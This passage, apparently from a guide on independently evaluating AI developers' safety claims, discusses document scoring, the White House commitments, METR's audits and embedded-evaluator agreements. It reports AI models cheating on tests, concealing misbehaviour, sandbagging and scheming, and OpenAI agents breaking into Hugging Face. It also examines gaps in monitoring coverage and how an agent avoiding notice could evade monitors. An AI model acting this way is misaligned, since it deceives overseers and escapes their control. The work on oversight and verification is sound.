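| Performance differs between the test and normal use | Volkswagen, emergency waits | Conditions differ, or users misremember | Change one test condition at a time |

The engineers' readings didn't bunch below the limit, which counts against two innocent explanations that Duflo and colleagues had to consider for the bunching in Gujarat. One is that plants were saving money by cleaning up just enough to comply. The other is that the regulator had set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the engineers' readings would have bunched below the limit too.

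Suppose the developer in the biology example requires at least 1,980 refusals out of 2,000 before it releases a model. Its last eight models, each tested on a fresh set of prompts, all scored between 1,980 and 1,984. Even if every model refuses 99.1% of such prompts on average, a single score would fall in that range slightly less than half the time, and all eight would do so less than once in 500 tries. The staff may have adjusted and retested each model until it passed, without falsifying anything. The evaluator could ask for the log of runs and test the final models on new prompts.

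A clean set of figures is weaker evidence if the developer knows exactly what the evaluator will look for. Bevan and Hood give the extreme example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical check on past death records would have identified him in 1988, but they thought that if he had known about the check, he would probably have stayed below its threshold. They recommend making some monitoring unpredictable, checking the underlying data and visiting in person. An evaluator can still set her rules in advance, as long as she gives them to a third party and publishes them after the tests.

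### What developers can keep doing

Developers should still measure their own systems, because they know them best. Their engineers can tell an evaluator which checkpoint went on sale, which tools it needs to perform well and where earlier versions failed. They can also test every week, not just before a release. An outsider who sets up the model badly could underestimate what it can do and call a dangerous system safe.

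Most distortion doesn't require deceit. Suppose a model gets an alarming score in the biology test, so the team spends two days looking for bugs, fixes the one it finds, and gets a less alarming score. That is careful work, but if the team never looks for bugs after a reassuring score, it will mostly remove the errors that made the model look dangerous. An evaluator can ask for the same two days of checking after a reassuring score without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

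The Gujarat reform kept private auditors but changed how they got their assignments, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. Similarly, in the biology example, the developer could run the 2,000 prompts while the evaluator supplies them, receives a complete log and repeats a random 20% on the same checkpoint. If someone had changed ten of the answers into refusals, the evaluator would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of those prompts. One mismatch wouldn't prove tampering, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on another run, but several would justify repeating the whole test.

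Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. The Gujarat regulator also had powers that a voluntary agreement with an AI developer lacks. It could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off. In the year before the study, about 10% of the plants in it had lost their water or power at least once.

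## Checking the goal against published documents

An evaluator of an AI company rarely has the Gujarat regulator's powers, but needs no permission to read what the company publishes. Safety frameworks, system cards and incident notices can show whether a developer kept a specific promise, such as testing a model before release. They are much weaker evidence of whether it achieved the safety goal behind the promise.

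### How to score the documents

1. The evaluator saves the version of the framework that applied when the model came out, and splits it into single commitments in their exact words.
2. She writes down what would count as evidence that the developer kept each commitment, which documents she will accept and a cut-off date.
3. She collects the system cards, policies, announcements and incident notices published by that date.
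4. Two people score every commitment separately, quoting the passage behind each score.
5. The company sees the draft and has a fixed time to point out documents they missed.
6. She publishes the scores and quotations, the company's reply, and the points on which the two scorers first disagreed.

She should save her own copy because developers often change a framework without clearly saying so. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. The developers' accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a partial mention counts as identifying a change. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. In nine cases, a developer put different text under the same web address or version label. The exact percentages are uncertain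 because a language model did much of the coding and no other person checked it independently.

The company's reply can correct mistakes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose, gave them about two months to reply, and those replies led to most of the score changes in that period. An evaluator should accept public documents but not private assurances, so that readers can check the final score.

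### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as testing, security and labelling AI-made images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes/no indicators taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks didn't count. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points (83.3%) and Apple earned four (13.3%). The average score was 53.3%.

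Two of the researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately, and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Some of that agreement is luck. If each scorer said "yes" 53% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the scorers achieved:

κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

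Before the whole team settled the differences, the raters' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. They disagreed on about seven indicators per company, worth 24 percentage points, so a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

Many disagreements came from the wording of the commitments. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what that required. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws, but Wang and colleagues refused the point because the company hadn't said that the scheme covered its AI systems. Another team could reasonably have decided either case differently.

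The highest average score, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-made audio and images. Half the companies made no models that produce either, but most of them got full marks because they had nothing to label. The other eight averaged 83.9%. When a company has nothing to label, an evaluator should mark the item "not applicable" and leave it out of the total.

The study's figures for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) contain a mistake. Its summary gives an average of 17% and lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, but the results section gives 22.9% and the table of scores gives Palantir all three points. Those three points explain the whole difference, since 8 of 48 is 17% and 11 of 48 is 23%. Outsiders can trace the mistake because Wang and colleagues published every score.

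### Grading frameworks and companies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed what companies promise, not what they have done. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework received between 0%, if it didn't mention the criterion, and 100%, if it met the highest possible standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" received a lower score than a commitment such as "we will".

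Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from much older industries. But a company that copied the best provision any competitor had published on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could promise far more without inventing new provisions.

Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. They disclosed this and published their reasoning for all 780 scores. Their figure for Anthropic covers version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. They warn that they scored whether a process was present, not how good it was. A company could score well for defining thresholds even if they were too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

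The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. Its Summer 2026 edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators using evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts chose their own weights for the indicators and graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
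| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The grades combine indicators about tests for dangerous capabilities with others that record whether a company answered the institute's survey or endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven largely agreed on a C+ or gave widely different grades that averaged to one. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

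Rankings also depend on what the scorers count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments. The index, which also covers testing and research, puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

### Comparing releases with promises

The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stricter rules, compares companies' releases with the promises in their frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports its findings for early 2026. The clearest case is xAI, whose August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Readers can still see that the score exceeded the limit and judge the excuse separately.

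Google's case requires more interpretation. It had promised new safety evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had done more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this model, which is plausible, but the documents don't prove it.

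#### One commitment from wording to score

According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, OpenAI's framework requires models above its High threshold to have "robust and effective safeguards" before deployment. In cybersecurity, these include safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. An evaluator could use this indicator: "Before releasing a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI had safeguards against such behaviour in place." As evidence, she would accept a description of these safeguards in any OpenAI document published by the release date.

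In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model called GPT‑5.3‑Codex. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first launch OpenAI is "treating as High" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", but adds that OpenAI has no definitive evidence that the model reaches the High threshold. The scorers first have to decide whether the promise applies to a model rated High only as a precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers took similar precautions in 2025, adding safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

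The scorers also have to decide which safeguards OpenAI promised. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework was "ambiguous" and that the company meant to require them only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher reports that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability, and that two outside commentators found the framework's wording clear.

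| Reading of the promise | What the evidence shows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It covers every model treated as High | The system card concedes that OpenAI's measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard | Not shown to be kept |
| It covers High models that can also work independently for long periods | OpenAI cannot robustly measure that ability | Undetermined |
| It covers only models proven to reach High | OpenAI has no definitive proof | Not applicable |

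If the scorers use a yes/no rule like that of Wang and colleagues, the first two readings both earn zero, so accepting OpenAI's interpretation wouldn't raise its score. The third could earn a point, as the companies with no images to label did. The first reading seems fairest, because OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards that go with a High rating. The evaluator should publish all three readings along with OpenAI's explanation, but she shouldn't let an explanation released with the model replace the wording the company had promised to follow.

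Incident notices can raise similar questions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to have met the framework's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which requires safeguards before development can continue. He could compare the notice with the framework, but determining whether the model met the threshold would require a review with access to OpenAI's internal assessment.

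### Why a high score can mislead

A document check can penalise a developer for being honest. Suppose an evaluator scores two invented developers on the safeguards in the biology example:

| Indicator | Candid developer | Vague developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a test result | Yes, 99.5% refusals with the ten failures described | Yes, "over 99%" |
| States that its filter covers all public traffic | No, it reports 96% | Yes, "our filters protect every user" |
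| States that specialists tested the released version | No, it explains that they tested an earlier checkpoint | Yes, "experts tested our model" |
| Names who can stop a release | Yes | No |
| Score | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The vague developer scores higher, even though nobody knows how much traffic its filter covers or which version its experts tested. The evaluator can avoid this by recording three answers for each commitment: whether the developer made the promise, whether it published evidence, and whether the evidence shows it kept the promise. On filter coverage, the answers are "yes, yes, no" for the candid developer and "yes, no, unknown" for the vague one.

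A developer can earn every point and still miss its goal, because safeguards that run exactly as promised can fail to stop an attacker. A developer may also lose points despite meeting its goal. With one exception, the White House commitments didn't require companies to publish what they had done, so a zero from Wang and colleagues means they found no adequate public evidence. A company may have had good reason not to publish details of its security, since thieves could use them.

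Outsiders can't always check a published result. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal software or on settings that customers can't use. Simula found similar practices across the industry, and thought Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google in some respects.

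Some developers publish no safety results for the product people use. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. A safety framework can't replace an evaluation of the agent, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and memory.

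#### The case for scoring disclosure

Public reporting was one of the eight White House commitments, so a company that published nothing about its model's limitations failed to show that it had kept that commitment. For the other seven, Wang and colleagues argue that companies that make public commitments should also show publicly how they keep them. They suggest a report six months after each commitment, and praise a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside its actions.

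Disclosure also gives later evaluators something to check. The Midas Project could show that xAI had exceeded its limit only because xAI had published a number. Stelling and colleagues note that California law now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance, so it is riskier for a developer to write "our filters protect every user" when the filters don't.

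But legal duties can also encourage developers to promise less. Gallagher reports that Anthropic met the California law with a separate document that was much thinner than its main safety policy, and doubts that a $1 million penalty would deter companies worth hundreds of billions. Evaluators should therefore score how specific a developer's promises are separately from whether it keeps them. Otherwise a developer could improve its score by deleting numerical targets it might miss.

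### When competitors test each other's models

Outsiders can go beyond the documents by testing a model after its release. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each company still controlled its own models but not the tests the other ran on them.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise, which tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, helped with misuse or could undermine human oversight. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that no single team could think of all the useful scenarios, which is a good reason to exchange tests.

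The exercise found differences between models that a single company's system card might not have revealed. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reports that models trained to reason before answering, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, resisted attempts to get past their safeguards, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable. VentureBeat reports that o3 was better aligned than Claude. This finding is more believable because Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish it about a competitor. In 13 scenarios designed to provoke scheming, every model's average scheming rate was below 25%, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* Reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates.

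Exchanging tests can also show whether a company's models have come to fit its own tests. Suppose company A's model passes 95% of A's tests and 80% of B's, while B's model passes 94% of B's tests and 82% of A's. Each model does worse on the competitor's tests, by 15 and 12 points respectively, so one set being harder can't explain both drops. The companies may have trained their models too closely to their own tests, or they may want different behaviour. Technology Magazine describes Claude as more cautious and OpenAI's models as more willing to answer, though sometimes less accurate as a result.

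Neither company examined the other's unreleased models, training records or logs of internal use. Anthropic also ran its tests with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off, so its results apply more to the models than to the systems the public used. In the biology example, a competitor could use its own prompts to test whether refusal training works on unfamiliar requests, but not to learn whether the filter covered every public route or whether the developer had tried ten checkpoints and reported the best.

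The results also went out of date quickly. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI (2025) had launched GPT‑5, which it said was substantially less prone to problems such as flattery and making things up. The exercise had tested earlier models, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's claim about the improvement.

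## Getting and using access inside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's public models from outside. But an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to check safety claims about how it trained a model or what the model does when the company's own staff use it. She has to decide what to ask for, then keep track of what she checked and what she took on trust.

### What each kind of access can test

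She should start from the claim and ask for whatever could show it to be false. For the biology example, the main options are:

| Access | Claim it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The released system, through a customer's account | The system declines dangerous requests from the public | What the model could do if someone got past the safeguards |
| The model without its safeguards | The model knows too little to help an attacker | Whether the filter works on real traffic |
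| The model's full written reasoning | The model didn't hold back because it recognised the test | Reasoning the model doesn't write down |
| Checkpoints, training data and rewards | Training didn't merely fit the model to the 2,000 prompts | Changes to the filter after training |
| Internal records, such as traffic logs and dated lists of test runs | The filter examined all the traffic, and the developer reported every run | Anything nobody recorded |
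| Staff | Nobody overrode a safeguard or ignored a warning | Whether their accounts are accurate and complete |

Developers have granted some of this access for years. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside testers in biology and cybersecurity had examined models with and without safeguards. Several other groups could read GPT-5's reasoning directly, which helped them look for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test. OpenAI also had specialists try their own biological scenarios on a model version that answers any request and rate how much its guidance would help a novice.

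By comparing checkpoints, an evaluator can tell real improvement from a closer fit to the test. Suppose that between two checkpoints the refusal rate rises from 90% to 99.5% on the developer's own prompts, but only from 90% to 91% on prompts the developer has never seen. Most of the published gain then comes from fitting the developer's prompts. She couldn't have found this by testing only the final model. Apollo Research says that incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face arose much too early in development for a test of the final checkpoint to catch them. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit from more of it, but an outsider who arrives after training can't observe what happened during it.

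Records and conversations with staff are most useful together. An engineer might mention that the filter was off for a weekend in April, which nobody would have looked for in six months of logs. Reviewers can then use the logs to check whether she remembered correctly and how much traffic went through unfiltered.

Sometimes outsiders can't run a test themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, it tested whether an attacker could retrain them to become dangerous. Few outside groups have the equipment to do that retraining, so OpenAI did it and asked outside groups to review its methods and results over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some of them. This kind of review can improve a test, but the developer still runs it and produces the results.

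Access is also less useful when evaluators have little time. Some reviewers get no access before release and others less than a week, while the longest assessments run for more than 20 working days. An evaluator with a week will mostly run tests she already has, but with a month she can write new ones, find out why they failed and run them again. Background information makes a short visit more useful because she can avoid repeating what the developer has already tested, but it also gives competitors or attackers more to steal if she handles it carelessly.

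### Assurance levels and compliance reviews

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of confidence, depending on how much the auditor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* to make this clear to readers. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including how it uses its models internally and who makes its safety decisions.

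The first level, AAL-1, matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of leading models. They think developers of the most advanced models should soon move up to AAL-2, where auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out significant deception by the company.

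An evaluator checking the claim that the filter examines all public traffic could read the developer's own coverage report, which would give a low level of assurance. Drawing a random sample from the raw logs would give more. To rule out deception, she would also need a way to confirm that nobody had deleted or invented entries before she arrived.

The levels describe the audit, so a system can get a bad result at AAL-2 and a good one at AAL-1. A developer that advertises its level without the audit's findings tells customers very little. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and so have an interest in developers adopting it. Not all the contributors endorse every part of the proposal.

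An auditor can check a company's claims about its systems, or check its conduct against its own policies, the law and industry practice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both. In a *third-party compliance review*, an outsider focuses on whether a developer follows its safety framework. This resembles scoring public documents, except that the reviewer can see the evidence behind them. If the framework promises that specialists will test the released version, she can ask for the dated test records and check whether the checkpoint they name is the one on sale. A vague claim such as "our filters protect every user" would no longer earn credit by itself. A candid developer could also show her security details that it had good reason not to publish.

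Like a high score on public documents, a good compliance review doesn't establish that the safeguards are strong enough to meet the goal.

### What METR checked and what it took on trust

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 drew on both its own tests and information from OpenAI. Before the model's release in August 2025, METR tested it and used AI to review its written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR couldn't see everything that might have made its results misleading, so it relied partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", which increased its confidence in the results.

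METR took OpenAI's word for its answers to the checklist, and readers couldn't see exactly what OpenAI had assured METR of. Answering a question about the published report, Lucas Sato said the redactions included details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of the redacted material affected METR's conclusions, but readers can't check this.

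METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol was clearer about its sources. It began by listing what OpenAI had provided: the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the model's software, and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report (METR, 2026).

METR tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

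It nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond the state of the art. With its own measurement inconclusive, that judgement rested on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. The main conclusions divide roughly like this:

| METR's conclusion | METR's own evidence | Evidence from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model isn't significantly beyond the state of the art | Inconclusive task results and the long-term trend | Other benchmark scores |
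| The model has some overt bad tendencies, such as cheating and concealing misbehaviour | Cheating during METR's tests | Incidents from use inside the company |
| OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies | The misbehaviour METR saw was fairly open | Information about its monitoring and training, and the incidents it chose to report |

The third conclusion is the least secure. METR reasoned that a company that catches and reports small problems would probably catch larger ones too. But it warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. An outsider can't determine whether they have by testing a finished model, and METR said that doing so would require deep access to internal systems.

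#### The right to publish

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it said it changed no conclusions or tone because of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The disclosure was exemplary because it told the public that OpenAI had this power and had not used it.

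Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show how broad such a power can be. Under these terms, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract are confidential, and testers need written approval before publishing. One excerpt exempts results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available, but the definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots". After the launch, an evaluator who made the checkpoint comparison described above could apparently publish the results from the released version but would need permission to publish those from any unreleased checkpoint. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

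### Two visits to OpenAI in the summer of 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate what its agents had done. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site and were invited back twice, for six days in total. They had far too much material to read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

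An evaluator who has to rely on AI tools to sort logs should measure what they miss. If the tools flag 400 of 50,000 log entries as worrying, she can read a random 300 of the other 49,600. Finding three that the tools should have flagged, or 1%, would suggest that they missed about 500 entries in total, more than they flagged. An estimate based on three cases is very rough, but she couldn't make one at all by reading only the flagged entries.

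In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring the AI agents its staff use. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI's computers, which never left the building.

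CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate of how much of the agents' traffic was eligible for monitoring. For agents running on GPT-5.5 or an equally or more powerful model, the share was between 75% and 94%. This doesn't measure how often a monitor would recognise something dangerous in the traffic it examined. If monitors caught 90% of dangerous actions in eligible traffic, and those actions were spread evenly across all the traffic, they would catch between about 68% and 85% overall. An agent trying to avoid notice wouldn't spread its actions evenly, so the share caught could be much lower.

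Outsiders could hardly have produced this estimate from published documents, and it gives OpenAI a specific number to improve. But while OpenAI received a 61-page report, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some previous evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two groups said they hadn't verified this. The estimate also describes the system on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system during the visit. An evaluator who cites the pilot should therefore date the coverage figure and present the fixes as OpenAI's claim.

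### The September pledges and who pays

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all leading developers to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture six days later. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards for this work existed yet.

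Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic justified this by citing the urgency of the work, and that it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. That arrangement would be closer to the reformed audits in Gujarat, where a central fund paid the auditors.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

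- Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. No developer should own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and be able to speak to the board without a filter.
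- Developers shouldn't be able to retaliate over an unflattering finding, whether by suing or by cutting off funds.
- Access should match that of the developer's own senior risk staff, except for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

Accenture appears to fail the first condition. Anthropic earlier announced a multi-year commercial partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models and a dedicated business group would help other companies use them. A harsh report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. This doesn't show that Accenture will soften its findings, and knowing how businesses use Claude may help it design realistic tests. But readers can't rule out that it softened them, so a finding in Anthropic's favour will carry less weight than the same finding from a group with no commercial stake in Claude.

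Unpaid evaluators also have ties to developers. METR, which was discussing a self-funded role at Anthropic, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have still questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it does accept model access and free usage from developers. An evaluator that needs a developer to grant access again has some reason to soften its criticism. METR reduces this dependence by testing some models without their developers' involvement, as it did with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, although it can't examine what happens inside a company that way.

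Individual employees can also have conflicts of interest. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer, which is a sensible rule for any evaluator whose staff own shares or are looking for jobs in the industry.

### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November and said they also supported its commitments under the White House Accord. The table combines OpenAI's account, as quoted by Mowshowitz and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, with details from Mother Jones.

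| Organisation | What it will assess | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards, including failures its monitors missed | Samples of checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records from that run, with METR setting its own priorities within agreed limits |
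| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI doesn't define |

METR and OpenAI had also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system. The Goodfire agreement differs because its results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the help. The agreement is better seen as assistance to the developer, and it carries little weight as independent verification.

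Apollo published the most detailed terms. Its six staff can examine code, data and training run records, but only for the agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can then tell readers how the removal affects the conclusion. This is better than the terms of the summer pilot.

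The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if it confirms the fact independently or OpenAI provides a *company attestation*, a formal statement that the fact is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that and explain how the refusal limits the findings.

In the biology example, an engineer might tell the evaluator that managers loosened the filter a week before launch. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator could look for the change in the software's history and publish it if she found it. Otherwise she would have to ask the developer to confirm it in a signed statement. The company would risk its reputation, and perhaps its legal position, if the statement were false, but the evaluator still wouldn't have checked the claim herself. She should label it as the company's statement every time she uses it.

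Attestation can also distort the overall picture. Suppose a reviewer learns ten things from staff, five of them flattering to the developer, and can't confirm any from records. If the developer attests to the five flattering ones and declines to attest to the rest, her report will contain five favorable facts and five refusals. A reader who skips the refusals will get too favorable an impression, even though every sentence in the report is true. She should put the number of refusals in the summary and say which conclusions they affect, as far as her access terms allow.

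### The dispute over employee-like access

Many researchers objected that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter someone with a complaint about management.

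OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Korbak knew the earlier arrangements firsthand, but OpenAI had just fired him. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, made a similar complaint about access and reported that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo's published terms confirm the main restrictions, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on trusting either critic.

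OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, argued that the access is deep where it matters most for the claims under assessment.

Her argument is reasonable when everyone has agreed in advance on the claim to be checked. To check whether one training run rewarded subversion, Apollo needs complete records of that run far more than it needs access to Slack. But the same records are poorly suited to finding a problem that nobody wrote into the contract. OpenAI says it wants assessors to uncover failures it hasn't anticipated, and chance conversations and internal messages are a good way to find them.

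Developers also worry about secrecy and security, and according to CNA they fear that evaluators could take what they learn to a competitor. That risk is real, and the summer pilot suggests one way to manage it. The two researchers read internal code under escort and on company computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, on site and under a stricter agreement. The signatories of the open letter also accept some secrecy, and would allow temporary redactions to protect interests such as intellectual property and public safety. These concerns are not a reason to let a company decide which of its staff an evaluator may hear from.

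The lack of standards is a weaker defence, because a company can adopt good terms before anyone requires them. AEF-1 already sets out some of these terms, and the letter lists METR's Frontier Risk Report as an early example of its use. Mowshowitz's position seems fair to both sides. He is glad that OpenAI brought in credible outsiders without being forced to, but he says it hasn't kept Altman's promise.

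### Terms to settle before starting

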